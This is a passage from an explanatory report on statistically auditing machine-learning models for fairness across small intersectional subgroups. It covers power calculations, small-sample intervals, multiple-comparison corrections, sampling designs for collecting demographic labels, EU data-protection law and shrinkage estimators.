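Published averages can make it hard to judge whether subgroups are large enough to compare, so an analyst needs the count for each cell. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on training fair models when subgroups are small, uses census data on income and forms every subgroup defined by one to four of the attributes race, sex, age band and country of origin. In one experiment, this gave 228 subgroups from 4,522 training records. The paper reports an average of 20 people per subgroup, 5 of them high earners, but these figures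 are the total numbers of people and high earners divided by the number of subgroups. Each person belongs to 15 overlapping subgroups, so the true average is nearer 300 people. That average is no more helpful, because it mixes broad groups such as "women" with cells that contain a handful of people.

### Who counts towards an error rate

A cell's total size can also be misleading, because a false negative rate is calculated only from people who are truly positive, such as those who have a disease or are qualified for a job. If 40% of applicants were qualified, the employer would have had to assess 250 older applicants from group B to get the 100 qualified ones in the example.

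Singh and colleagues account for this in their formulas by dividing the variance of a false negative rate by the share of people who have the condition. In their example, a model predicts which Americans have high incomes. Detecting a 9-point gap in selection rates between Black and white people requires 855 people, while detecting a larger, 11-point gap in true positive rates requires 1,379.

Both totals assume the most efficient division of the sample, in which each group's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its metric. Here that means nearly equal numbers from each group. Black people made up 7% of the data, and for a random sample with that share, the formula gives about 3,400 people for the gap in selection rates instead of 855.

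Deaths in intensive care show how quickly the relevant counts fall. Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, evaluated models that predict them, using MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital records. Their test set had 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death. Crossing five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance gave 30 cells:

| | Smallest | Median | Largest |
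|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in a cell | 9 | 45.5 | 817 |
| Deaths in a cell | 1 | 5 | 101 |

Thirteen of the 30 cells had fewer than five deaths. There were 106 Black women whose insurance was classed as "Other", but only five of them died. The model identified two of the five, a true positive rate of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 77%.

Even the cells with the most deaths allow only a coarse comparison. These were white men and white women on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people, with 101 and 86 deaths. The model identified 78% of the deaths among the men and 71% among the women. The minimum detectable difference is about 18 percentage points, so a real gap of 7 points would probably go unnoticed. For false positive rates, which depend on the hundreds of survivors in each cell, the minimum detectable difference is about 6.5 points.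 An audit of this model could therefore have good power to detect differences in false alarms but poor power to detect differences in missed deaths among the same patients.

### Tests for very small cells

The standard error formula can fail badly when a cell has only a few people. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from census data in which the model selected neither of the two people in a cell. The estimated selection rate is 0%, so p(1 − p) is also zero and the cell appears to add no uncertainty. The resulting 95% interval for the gap between this cell and everyone else runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a cell of two people. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the data, gives the same interval because every resample of two unselected people has a selection rate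 of zero.

Ferrara and colleagues therefore choose the test according to the size of the counts. They count the selected and unselected people inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, the Dirichlet-multinomial test:

1. Before using the data, treat every possible division of the population among the four categories as equally likely.
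2. Update this starting assumption, called a prior, with the four counts. The result is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each division now is.
3. Draw many divisions at random from that distribution and calculate the gap in selection rates for each.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of these gaps. If it excludes zero, report a disparity.

For the cell of two people, this range runs from −19 to +49 points, which reflects much better how little anyone knows. For a cell of 1,522 people, the two methods give almost identical intervals. The cutoff of 30 doesn't seem critical. Across repeated splits of the census data, the procedure reported 1,097 disparities with a cutoff of 30, 1,098 with a cutoff of 10, and 1,159 with a cutoff of 1. The extra disparities at a cutoff of 1 are probably mostly false alarms.

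In the smallest cells, the prior largely determines the result. Replacing the neutral prior with one based on the training data lowered the upper end of the interval for the two-person cell from +49 points to +1.4 in one version. An analyst using such a test should choose the prior in advance and also report the result under an alternative prior.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate a resolution limit, the smallest disparity that could be significant in a subgroup of a given size. If a model rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least 6 people in a subgroup of 10 for the disadvantage to be significant. If it rejects 50% overall, it must reject at least 9 of the 10. If it rejects 90% overall, even a subgroup in which everyone is rejected must have at least 35 members for the disadvantage to be significant.

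These limits describe observed disparities, so they are more lenient than minimum detectable effects. If a subgroup's true rejection rate were 60%, twice the overall rate of 30%, a sample of 10 would contain 6 or more rejections only 63% of the time. False alarms can also be more common than the nominal 5%. If the subgroup's true rate were also 30%, the test would indicate a disadvantage at 6 or more rejections and an advantage at zero. One or the other would occur by chance about 7.5% of the time.

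*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measures power directly, by creating artificial data with a known disparity. The model correctly identified 85% of positive cases in a very large reference group and 70% in each small cell, a true gap of 15 points. The researchers then counted how often a test at the 5% level detected the gap:

| People with the condition in the cell | Cells in which the test detected the gap |
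|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 50 | 58% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

The percentages are rough because each comes from about 60 cells, but they agree with the simpler calculation. When one group is very large, the standard error depends almost entirely on the small cell, and the formula gives 80% power at about 73 people in that cell. This agreement suggests that auditors could plan with the formula instead of running simulations. The figures apply only to this gap and these rates, and a gap half as large would need roughly four times as many people.

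The paper proposes a training method that avoids fitting noise by correcting disparities mainly where they exceed what chance could explain. In cells with about six positive cases each, a conventional fairness penalty reduced the average gap by 9 points on the training data but by less than 4 on new data. The researchers acknowledge that their method may leave a real disparity in a very small group uncorrected. They recommend treating such a group's result as unresolved and looking for other evidence of harm, such as how the decision procedure works and which features it uses.

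The choice of test also affects power. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a method for auditing subgroups, a permutation test had almost no power to detect moderate differences that another test found at the same sample size.

### Testing many comparisons

A test at the 5% level will flag one in twenty comparisons where no disparity exists. If there are no real disparities, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% with 10 independent comparisons and 87% with 40. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used artificial data that included ten small cells with no real disparity, and the test flagged at least one of them in 6 of 10 runs.

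In the MIMIC-IV results, the model identified 17 of 18 deaths among Black women on Medicare but 2 of 5 among Black women with "Other" insurance. Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for counts this small, gives a p-value of about 0.02, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 2% of the time. That would count as significant for a single comparison, but 30 cells form 435 pairs, and anyone who searches them for the largest differences should expect to find some like this even if the model is equally accurate for everyone.

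The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. If the employer plans four comparisons (the ethnic gap, the age gap in each group and the interaction), each p-value must be below 1.25%. The ethnic gap and group A's age gap are still significant, with p-values of about 0.2% and 0.3%. The correction raises every minimum detectable effect by about a fifth, so the smallest detectable interaction rises from 14 points to 17. Correcting for all 780 pairwise comparisons among 40 cells raises the minimum detectable difference from 20 points to about 35.

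The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold, which is 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests. The largest p-value that falls below its threshold is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. With four tests, the thresholds are 1.25%, 2.5%, 3.75% and 5%. If the p-values were 0.2%, 0.3%, 3% and 20%, this procedure would flag the first three and Bonferroni only the first two.

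This seems a reasonable choice for an audit that screens many cells and then investigates the flagged ones. Bonferroni is safer when a single finding could lead to an accusation of discrimination. Ferrara and colleagues' published procedure includes no correction for multiple comparisons, so an analyst who applies it to many subgroups has to add one.

After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* reports significant gaps in true positive rates in about 61 of 221 subgroups in the census data, and in an average of 0.3 of 31 subgroups in a set of German credit records. The German test sets had only 500 people, so the low count is only weak evidence that the credit model was fair.

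An analyst who looks at all the cells and then tests only the worst has in effect made every comparison, and should correct for all of them. Correcting for more comparisons leaves less power for each, so it is better to fix a short list in advance.

### Why the largest gap is too large

Many audits summarise their results by the gap between the best and worst cells. This figure is biased upwards. Each cell's measured rate is its true rate plus some random error, and the highest measured rate tends to belong to a cell whose error happened to be positive. The lowest tends to belong to one whose error was negative. Suppose a model wrongly rejects exactly 15% of people in every cell, and the employer divides 2,000 applicants evenly:

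| Cells | People per cell | Average gap between highest and lowest measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 point |
| 10 | 200 | 8 points |
| 40 | 50 | 21 points |
| 80 | 25 | 33 points |

The true gap is zero in every row. The same bias helps explain why the worst cell changed so often between Tomar's repeated audits.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that this problem affects every common summary they examined, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the average distance from the mean. The bias is worst when some groups are small. In the census data they used, some cells defined by race and gender had fewer than 50 people, and many defined by race and ten-year age band had only one.

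Bootstrapped gaps are even larger on average than the measured ones, because each resample adds random error to rates that already contain some. Lum and colleagues found that bootstrap confidence intervals often missed the true value. Leaving out small cells reduces the bias but removes the people an intersectional analysis is meant to include.

They propose measuring the variance of the rates across cells, because its bias has a simple form:

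expected variance of measured rates = true variance + average squared standard error

The analyst can estimate the last term and subtract it. Confidence intervals need a second subtraction to remove the error that the bootstrap adds. On the census data, the uncorrected measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. But the corrected variance describes the spread across all cells, so it doesn't show which cell fares worst or how badly.

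To see how large the largest gap would be by chance alone, an analyst can randomly reassign people to cells many times, keeping the cell sizes the same, and record the largest gap each time. To estimate the worst cell's rate without this bias, the analyst can identify the cell in one half of the data and measure its rate in the other half, though this makes the estimate less precise. Pooling information across cells also reduces the noise.

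Ranking attributes by the size of their gaps can therefore point an audit in the wrong direction. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. For each attribute, they measured the largest difference between any two groups in either true or false positive rates. They then compared it with a minimum detectable effect based on the number of positive cases in the smallest group. Some of their results, averaged over the diseases, were:

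| Attribute | Largest gap | Groups | Positive cases in smallest group | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and insurance crossed | 70 points | 14 | 3 | 102 points | Not tested |
| Insurance | 51 points | 4 | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 5 | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 2 | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
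| Age | 11 points | 4 | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 2 | 112 | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 2 | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

Crossing race with insurance produced the largest gap in the study, but the smallest cell had about three positive cases. The minimum detectable effect for that cell was 102 points, so even a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, might go undetected. Race had a larger gap than food security, but the gap was significant for fewer diseases. Across the 15 attributes tested, the size of the gap had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the number of diseases for which the gap was significant. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable effect raised the correlation to 0.78.

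These minimum detectable effects are only a rough guide. The disability gap was significant for all 16 diseases, although it was little more than half the calculated minimum. One likely reason is that the calculation uses only positive cases in the smallest group, while the measured gap may be in false positive rates, which depend on many more people. Roy and colleagues found no significant age gap for any disease, but they don't treat this as evidence that the model was fair to patients of different ages, because the minimum detectable effect was three times the measured gap.

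## Collecting the missing labels

The employer can learn the ages of group B's 400 qualified applicants directly by asking them. Asking costs money and intrudes on people's privacy, so suppose the employer collects only 144 answers. How much it learns depends on whom it asks.

### Whom to ask

Suppose that 100 of the 400 people are older, and that the model wrongly rejected 22 of them and 50 of the 300 younger people. The true rejection rates are then 22% for older people and 16.7% for younger people, but the employer knows only that the model rejected 72 people in total.

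Asking a random sample of 144 people their ages would reach about 36 older people, about 8 of whom the model wrongly rejected. The estimate needs no weighting, and the same ages would work equally well for testing another metric or a later model.

To get more people from a rare subgroup, auditors often fix the number of people from each group instead of sampling at random. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes half of each test sample from each of two groups, whatever their shares of the population. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), sampling by group keeps the number of people needed for the fairness test from growing with the number of groups.

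Such designs require the auditor to know people's groups before choosing whom to ask. The employer doesn't know group B's ages, but it could use a predictor to guide the choice. The better predictor from the earlier example would label 110 of the 400 people as "older", 80 of them correctly. Asking 72 of those 110 and 72 of the other 290 would reach about 57 older people, 13 of them wrongly rejected. Prediction errors do less harm here than when predictions replace the labels, because everyone who answers gives a true age. A poor predictor wastes some of the budget but doesn't bias a properly weighted result.

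The employer could ask all 72 people the model rejected and a random 72 of the other 328. This would reach all 22 wrongly rejected older people, nearly three times as many as a random sample of the same size would. Medical researchers often face a similar problem when they have outcomes for everyone but a measurement is too expensive to take for all of them. *Improving Estimation Efficiency for Two-Phase, Outcome-Dependent Sampling Studies* (2022) describes the usual solution, which is to take the measurement in a subsample chosen partly by outcome.

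The employer can also combine the last two designs by asking everyone the model rejected and, among the rest, 36 people the predictor labels "older" and 36 it labels "younger". The table compares the designs, assuming that everyone answers and that the predictor's errors are unrelated to rejection. The last column is the minimum detectable effect for the age gap in group B.

| People asked | Older people reached | Wrongly rejected older people reached | Smallest age gap reliably detectable |
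|---|---|---|---|
| 144 at random | 36 | 8 | 22 points |
| 72 predicted older, 72 predicted younger | 57 | 13 | 20 points |
| All 72 rejected, 72 others at random | 39 | 22 | 17 points |
| All 72 rejected, 36 others predicted older, 36 predicted younger | 50 | 22 | 15 points |
| All 400 | 100 | 22 | 13 points |

The combined design is nearly as precise as asking everyone, with little more than a third of the labels. It reaches fewer older people than sampling by predicted age alone, but more of the older people whom the model rejected, who are scarcer. *Two-Phase Sampling Designs and Analysis Approaches for Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) similarly finds that sampling by outcome is more efficient than random sampling, but recommends also using other recorded characteristics when they explain much of the outcome. None of these designs could reliably detect a gap of 5 or 6 points.

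### Weighting the results back

If the employer asks all 72 rejected people and 72 others, half of its sample will be rejected people, compared with 18% of group B. The raw rejection rates in the sample would be 56% for older people (22 of 39) and 48% for younger people (50 of 105). *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) warns that ignoring how people entered the subsample can distort the results. The simplest remedy is to weight each person by the inverse of their known chance of selection.

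The employer was certain to ask each rejected person, so their weight is 1. Everyone else had a 72 in 328 chance, so their weight is 328 / 72, or about 4.56:

| | Rejected | Not rejected, in the sample | Not rejected, weighted | Estimated rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 22 | 17 | 77.4 | 22 / 99.4 = 22.1% |
| Younger | 50 | 55 | 250.6 | 50 / 300.6 = 16.6% |

The estimated age gap is 5.5 points, close to the true 5.3.

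If the employer asked only the 72 rejected people, it would learn that 22 were older but not how many older people there were in total, and no weight can represent people who had no chance of selection. A reliable outside figure could fill this gap. If 25% of group B's qualified applicants are older, the older cell's rejection rate is 22 out of 100, and 72 labels are enough. But if the share could be anything from 15% to 35%, the rate could be anything from 37% down to 16%. With the other 72 labels, from people the model didn't reject, the employer doesn't have to rely on an outside figure.

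A sample built around one model's rejections is also less useful for testing the next model. If a new version rejects different people, many of them will be missing from the sample. Those included will often have a weight of 4.56, so a few answers could strongly affect the estimate.

### When people do not answer

These weights correct for the employer's choice of whom to ask, but people also choose whether to answer. Suppose only half of the rejected people reply, regardless of age, while everyone else in the sample replies. Keeping the rejected people's weight at 1 would roughly halve both estimated rejection rates. The employer knows that the model rejected 72 people, so it can correct this by doubling that weight.

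The correction fails if whether people answer depends on their age as well as on whether they were rejected. Suppose 11 of the 22 rejected older people answer, compared with 40 of the 50 rejected younger people. Scaling these 51 answers up to 72 gives rejection rates of 16.7% for older people and 18.4% for younger people. Older people then appear to be rejected slightly less often, although their true rejection rate is about 5 points higher. A random sample would have the same bias, so this isn't a reason to prefer random sampling.

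The employer can still calculate bounds by considering every possible age for the 21 people who didn't answer. If all of them were younger, the age gap would be −7 points, and if all were older, it would be +15. To narrow that range, the employer could choose some of the 21 at random and try harder to reach them, for example by offering payment. Asking future applicants for their ages when they apply would be better still, because nobody can then refuse in response to a rejection.

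Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that members of disadvantaged groups have good reason to withhold demographic information when sharing it is optional, since institutions have often subjected them to intrusive data collection. The paper gives no response rates, so an analyst can't use it to estimate the bias from refusals. The analyst should report the response rate separately for each known group and outcome. Equal rates would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out bias, because refusals could still depend on age within each group.

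Observers can supply labels for people who don't answer. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, self-reports are probably the most accurate labels but leave the most gaps, while observers' labels are more complete but much less accurate. An analysis based on self-reports can also miss discrimination that depends on how others perceive a person's race. But the employer wants applicants' real ages, and mixing observers' guesses with self-reports would concentrate the errors among people who chose not to answer.

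### Purpose-built test sets

An organisation can test its model on a separate, fully labelled dataset instead of asking its own users or applicants for their protected attributes. The dataset's creators can recruit people from every intersectional subgroup and record the same attributes for everyone.

Fair-Speech, Meta's dataset for testing speech recognition, shows that researchers can collect several demographic labels from each speaker. In *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*, Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) paid 593 people in the United States to record voice commands. The speakers consented to research use and reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language. The terms of use forbid training a model to predict those labels.

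Complete labels let later researchers check whether a gap in one attribute is due to another. One version of the Whisper speech recognition model got 7.9% of men's words wrong and 3.9% of women's. It also made about twice as many errors on people aged 31 to 45 as on those aged 46 to 65, which is strange because voices change little in middle age. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out that men in the dataset were far more likely than women to be Black. They tested three models and compared subgroups that differed in only one attribute. The overall age and gender gaps disappeared, but all three models still performed worse for Black speakers.

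The subgroups are small, so the disappearance of those gaps is weaker evidence than the persistence of the racial gap. Herron and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in error rates takes about 35 speakers per group. Crossing only age, gender and ethnicity divides Fair-Speech into 56 subgroups that average fewer than 11 speakers each. The dataset's roughly 26,500 recordings can't make up for the shortage of speakers, because many come from the same people.

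Recruitment also left gaps. Veliche and colleagues excluded people aged 66 or over and non-binary speakers because they had too few of each, and the dataset has no children. Researchers therefore can't use it to measure how well a model works for older members of any ethnic group, even though old age is one of the times voices change most. Only 17 of its speakers are Middle Eastern or North African. Herron and colleagues note that another speech dataset, from the audio company Sonos, records ethnicity for only a small portion of its speakers, so nobody can adjust for ethnicity in the rest.

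Other test sets add labels to existing material. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) labels faces in 16,256 photographs from a standard face-detection dataset. One annotator judged each person's sex and ethnicity, using four categories for ethnicity. The dataset has no age labels, so it can't be used to compare older and younger people within any ethnic group. About 71% of the images show White people, and the smallest group, Black women, has 609 images.

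The annotator could mark a face as "undetermined" or, if it fitted none of the four ethnic categories, as "other". The researchers removed every photograph containing a face marked either way, including everyone else in it. They also removed photographs with very small, blurred or hidden faces. These removals make comparisons cleaner, but a detector that treats groups equally in clear photographs might not do so in poor ones.

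To check the labels, Moussi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on numerical descriptions of the faces, and it reproduced most of the annotator's choices. This is evidence that the annotator was consistent, but not that the people in the photographs would describe themselves the same way.

A purpose-built set can reveal that a model handles some people's voices or faces badly, and it can include enough people from rare cells to measure an interaction. However, it can't show how often the model fails in the population that uses it. This matters more for the employer than for a speech recognition company, because volunteers' CVs might differ from those of group B's real applicants in the features that lead the model to reject people. The employer could use a purpose-built set to decide whether to investigate further, but not to replace labels for its own applicants.

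### What European law allows

The main European restriction comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which in principle prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, points out that these categories don't include age or gender. The employer therefore doesn't need a special exception to ask for ages, although the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply, including the rule against collecting more data than necessary. It does need an exception to use the ethnicity labels it would combine with the ages.

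Explicit consent is one possible exception, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often can't obtain valid consent. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, added an exception for detecting and correcting bias. This exception was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly those that develop such systems or put them on the market. An employer that bought a screening tool would normally have been a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system, so it could not have relied on the exception.

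The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. It replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may process special categories of data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. The conditions are:

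- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes, for example).
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
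- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The European Commission had proposed a looser standard of "necessity". The Council and Parliament both insisted on "strict necessity", according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had also recommended strict necessity in January 2026.

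van Bekkum was writing about Article 10(5), but the new article keeps its conditions. He argues that strict necessity favours using a subsample of the data where that is enough. This gives the employer a legal reason as well as a financial one to prefer 144 well-chosen people to all 400. A power calculation and a set of bounds too wide to be useful would also seem to be good evidence for the required records, since they show how many labels the analysis needs and why existing data can't answer the question.

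The ban on access by other parties could make independent audits harder. Van Bekkum reads it as ruling out data-sharing platforms, though he thinks a provider could still receive anonymised data from bodies such as national statistics offices. Because of the deletion rule, an organisation may also have to collect new labels to test a later model.

Article 4a permits this processing but doesn't require deployers to test for bias. The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to examine data for bias. The 2026 regulation postponed that requirement to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety legislation.

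Some details remain unsettled in December 2026. The Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, including for bias detection. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported in *A view from Brussels* in mid-2026 that a final version could follow by the end of the year. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process on 1 July, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

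### Should an organisation collect the labels at all?

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting more data in the name of fairness can harm the people it is supposed to help, though they don't oppose all collection. Someone who learns a person's ethnicity or sexuality can use it to discriminate, and removing names doesn't always prevent identification. Companies may also share data with government agencies, and data about some members of a group can expose others who shared nothing. They cite the American immigration authorities, which bought mobile phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

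Organisations may also find new uses for data after collecting it. The US government developed the PATTERN tool to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, it told officials to use the tool to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Discovering such uses can make people more guarded. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status there after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. One organisation's misuse of data could therefore lower response rates for other organisations' audits.

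Another objection is that a company that holds the labels also has the power to choose the fairness metric, so it can adjust its system until that metric looks good without much improving people's experience. When the main harm comes from using the system at all, Andrus and Villeneuve think collecting demographic data probably does more harm than good, because it draws attention to biases that seem fixable. They suggest interviews and other small-scale research as another way to find unequal treatment.

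Technical safeguards address only some of these concerns. Secure multiparty computation lets organisations calculate group totals from encrypted data without seeing anyone's label. Other methods merge categories until nobody has a unique combination of characteristics, or alter some answers at random. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that these anonymisation methods can distort results. The distortion could be especially serious for an intersectional analysis, because merging the small cells that hold the rarest combinations removes the comparison of interest.

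None of these methods gives people control over how an organisation uses their data. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore recommend data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data that people have pooled voluntarily, and data cooperatives, which the members run themselves. Members could help choose the categories, the permitted uses and the definition of fairness. But poorer people might join mainly for the payment, which would leave them with less privacy than others. Companies have little reason to work with such bodies unless someone compels them. In the EU, if an organisation relied on Article 4a, the arrangement would have to respect that article's ban on access by other parties.

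These objections seem strongest against permanent collection from everyone, and weaker against asking a small sample once, for a stated purpose, and then deleting the answers. The employer's case for asking also depends on what it would do with the result. If it does not intend to change or withdraw the model, applicants in group B would take on a privacy risk without any benefit.

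## Estimating error rates in small labelled subgroups

Suppose the employer asks a random 100 of group B's 400 qualified applicants for their ages, and everyone answers. Of the 25 who are older, the model wrongly rejected 8, or 32%. Of the 75 who are younger, it wrongly rejected 10, or 13%. The older cell's rejection rate is now identified, but with only 25 people the estimate is rough.

The 32% is a direct estimate, meaning it uses only the people in the cell. An analyst can report it with an interval suited to small counts, or combine it with information from other cells. Combining usually makes the estimate more accurate, but it can hide an unusually high error rate in one cell.

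### Intervals for small counts

The normal interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The table compares it with three alternatives, all at the 95% level, for cells of 25 people:

| Wrongly rejected | Normal | Bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 25 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13% | 0% to 14% |
| 1 of 25 | −4% to 12% | 0% to 12% | 1% to 20% | 0% to 20% |
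| 8 of 25 | 14% to 50% | 16% to 52% | 17% to 52% | 15% to 54% |

With 8 errors, the choice of interval method hardly matters. With no errors, the normal and bootstrap intervals have zero width, for the same reason they failed in the two-person census cell described earlier. Yet if the model wrongly rejected 10% of such people, a sample of 25 would contain no errors about 7% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids this by giving each possible true rate its own standard error. It contains every rate p for which:

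|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a cell of 25 people has a measured error rate of zero, the 95% Wilson interval still includes a true rate of 10%, because the standard error at that rate is 6 points and zero is only 1.7 standard errors away. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of standard errors. It excludes a rate only if, at that rate, a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees at least 95% coverage but often makes the interval wider than necessary. If the true rate is 5%, the normal-approximation interval contains it in only 72% of samples of 25 people, compared with 97% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson.

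Bootstrapping a whole dataset can also produce resamples that contain nobody from a small cell. For a cell of three people in a large dataset, this happens in about 5% of resamples. In *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) tested bootstrapping on artificial data with one sparse subgroup. When a resample missed that subgroup, their estimate of unfairness depended on the smoothing values they chose to avoid dividing by zero. A Bayesian estimate was more accurate at every sample size they tried.

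Another remedy is to estimate the variance of one person's outcome from all cells together, then divide it by each cell's size to get the variance of that cell's estimated rate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong et al., 2024) found that normal confidence intervals built this way had close to the stated coverage in hospital data. Normal intervals based on each cell's own variance, and bootstrap intervals, contained the true value much less often than they should have. Pooling the variance assumes that outcomes vary equally in every cell, which is only roughly true of error rates.

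The free Python toolbox *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), designed mainly for medical imaging, can apply such methods to many subgroups at once. It produces a report from a table of predictions, true outcomes and patient characteristics, using Wilson intervals for rates and bootstrap intervals for metrics that lack a suitable interval formula. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the maximum number of attributes to combine.

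The toolbox tests each subgroup against people who differ from it on every attribute, which requires far fewer tests than comparing all pairs. It then applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. This limits false alarms as strictly as the ordinary Bonferroni correction and can detect more real differences.

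These tests are not evidence of an interaction. In the hiring example, the toolbox would compare older people in group B with younger people in group A. If the true rates were 22.5% and 10%, the gap would be 12.5 points even though the separate effects of age and ethnicity explain all of it.

The choice of metric also affects which subgroup differences a report shows. Sutariya and Petersen trained a model to recognise malignant skin lesions and found significant differences between subgroups in accuracy but not in AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The accuracy gaps apparently arose mainly because malignant lesions were more common in some subgroups than in others.

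### How shrinkage works

A better interval describes the uncertainty honestly but doesn't reduce it. Shrinkage reduces it by moving a cell's direct estimate towards a value predicted from other cells. For older people in group B, the prediction without an interaction is 22.5%, as in the earlier calculation that borrowed group A's 6-point age gap. The combined estimate is a weighted average:

combined estimate = w × direct estimate + (1 − w) × prediction

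w = (typical departure)² / ( (typical departure)² + (standard error)² )

The typical departure is the standard deviation of the differences between cells' true rates and their predicted rates. Suppose it is 5 points. If the prediction is right, the standard error for 25 people is √(0.225 × 0.775 / 25), or 8.35 points. The weight on the direct estimate is then 5² / (5² + 8.35²), or about 0.26, and the combined estimate is 0.26 × 32% + 0.74 × 22.5% = 25.0%.

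The standard error here comes from the predicted rate, not the measured one. If the model had wrongly rejected none of the 25 people, the measured rate would give a standard error of zero and a weight of 1, so there would be no shrinkage when shrinkage matters most. Using the predicted rate would keep the weight at 0.26 and give a combined estimate of 16.6%.

The weight increases with the number of labelled people. If the measured rate were 32% each time, the results would be:

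| Older people labelled in group B | Weight on the direct estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5% |
| 25 | 0.26 | 25.0% |
| 100 | 0.59 | 28.1% |
| 400 | 0.85 | 30.6% |

If nobody in a cell is labelled, there is no direct estimate, so the model returns only its own prediction. It would still produce an interval, from about 13% to 32%, but this comes entirely from the assumed typical departure of 5 points. Shrinkage can therefore improve the estimate for a small cell but can't replace the labels missing from a structural gap. An analyst should check how many labelled people each estimate is based on, because software may print estimates that use labelled data and those that don't in the same format.

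With many labelled cells, the analyst can use the data to estimate how far true rates typically depart from their predictions. Suppose the measured rates in many cells of 25 people differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and chance alone would produce 8.4 points. The standard deviation of the true departures is then about √(9.7² − 8.4²), or 5 points. Lum and colleagues use the same kind of subtraction to correct the spread between groups. Methods that estimate the typical departure this way are called empirical Bayes. The employer has only four cells, too few for this calculation, so its figure of 5 points would be a judgement.

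### Early Bayesian models and structured regression

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to ε, the ratio-based metric from their work on differential fairness. In the Adult census data, crossing gender with nationality and race reduced the smallest group from 9,216 people to 5.

Their main proposal is a hierarchical logistic regression. It predicts each cell's outcome from its attributes without any interaction, then lets the cell depart from that prediction as far as its data justify. They compared this with simpler methods by estimating ε for a model's decisions from 1% of the data and measuring how far each result fell from the full-data value:

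| Average error in ε | Census data | COMPAS reoffending data |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 2.11 | 0.54 |
| Direct estimates with smoothed counts | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Bayesian logistic regression, no interaction | 0.57 | 0.21 |
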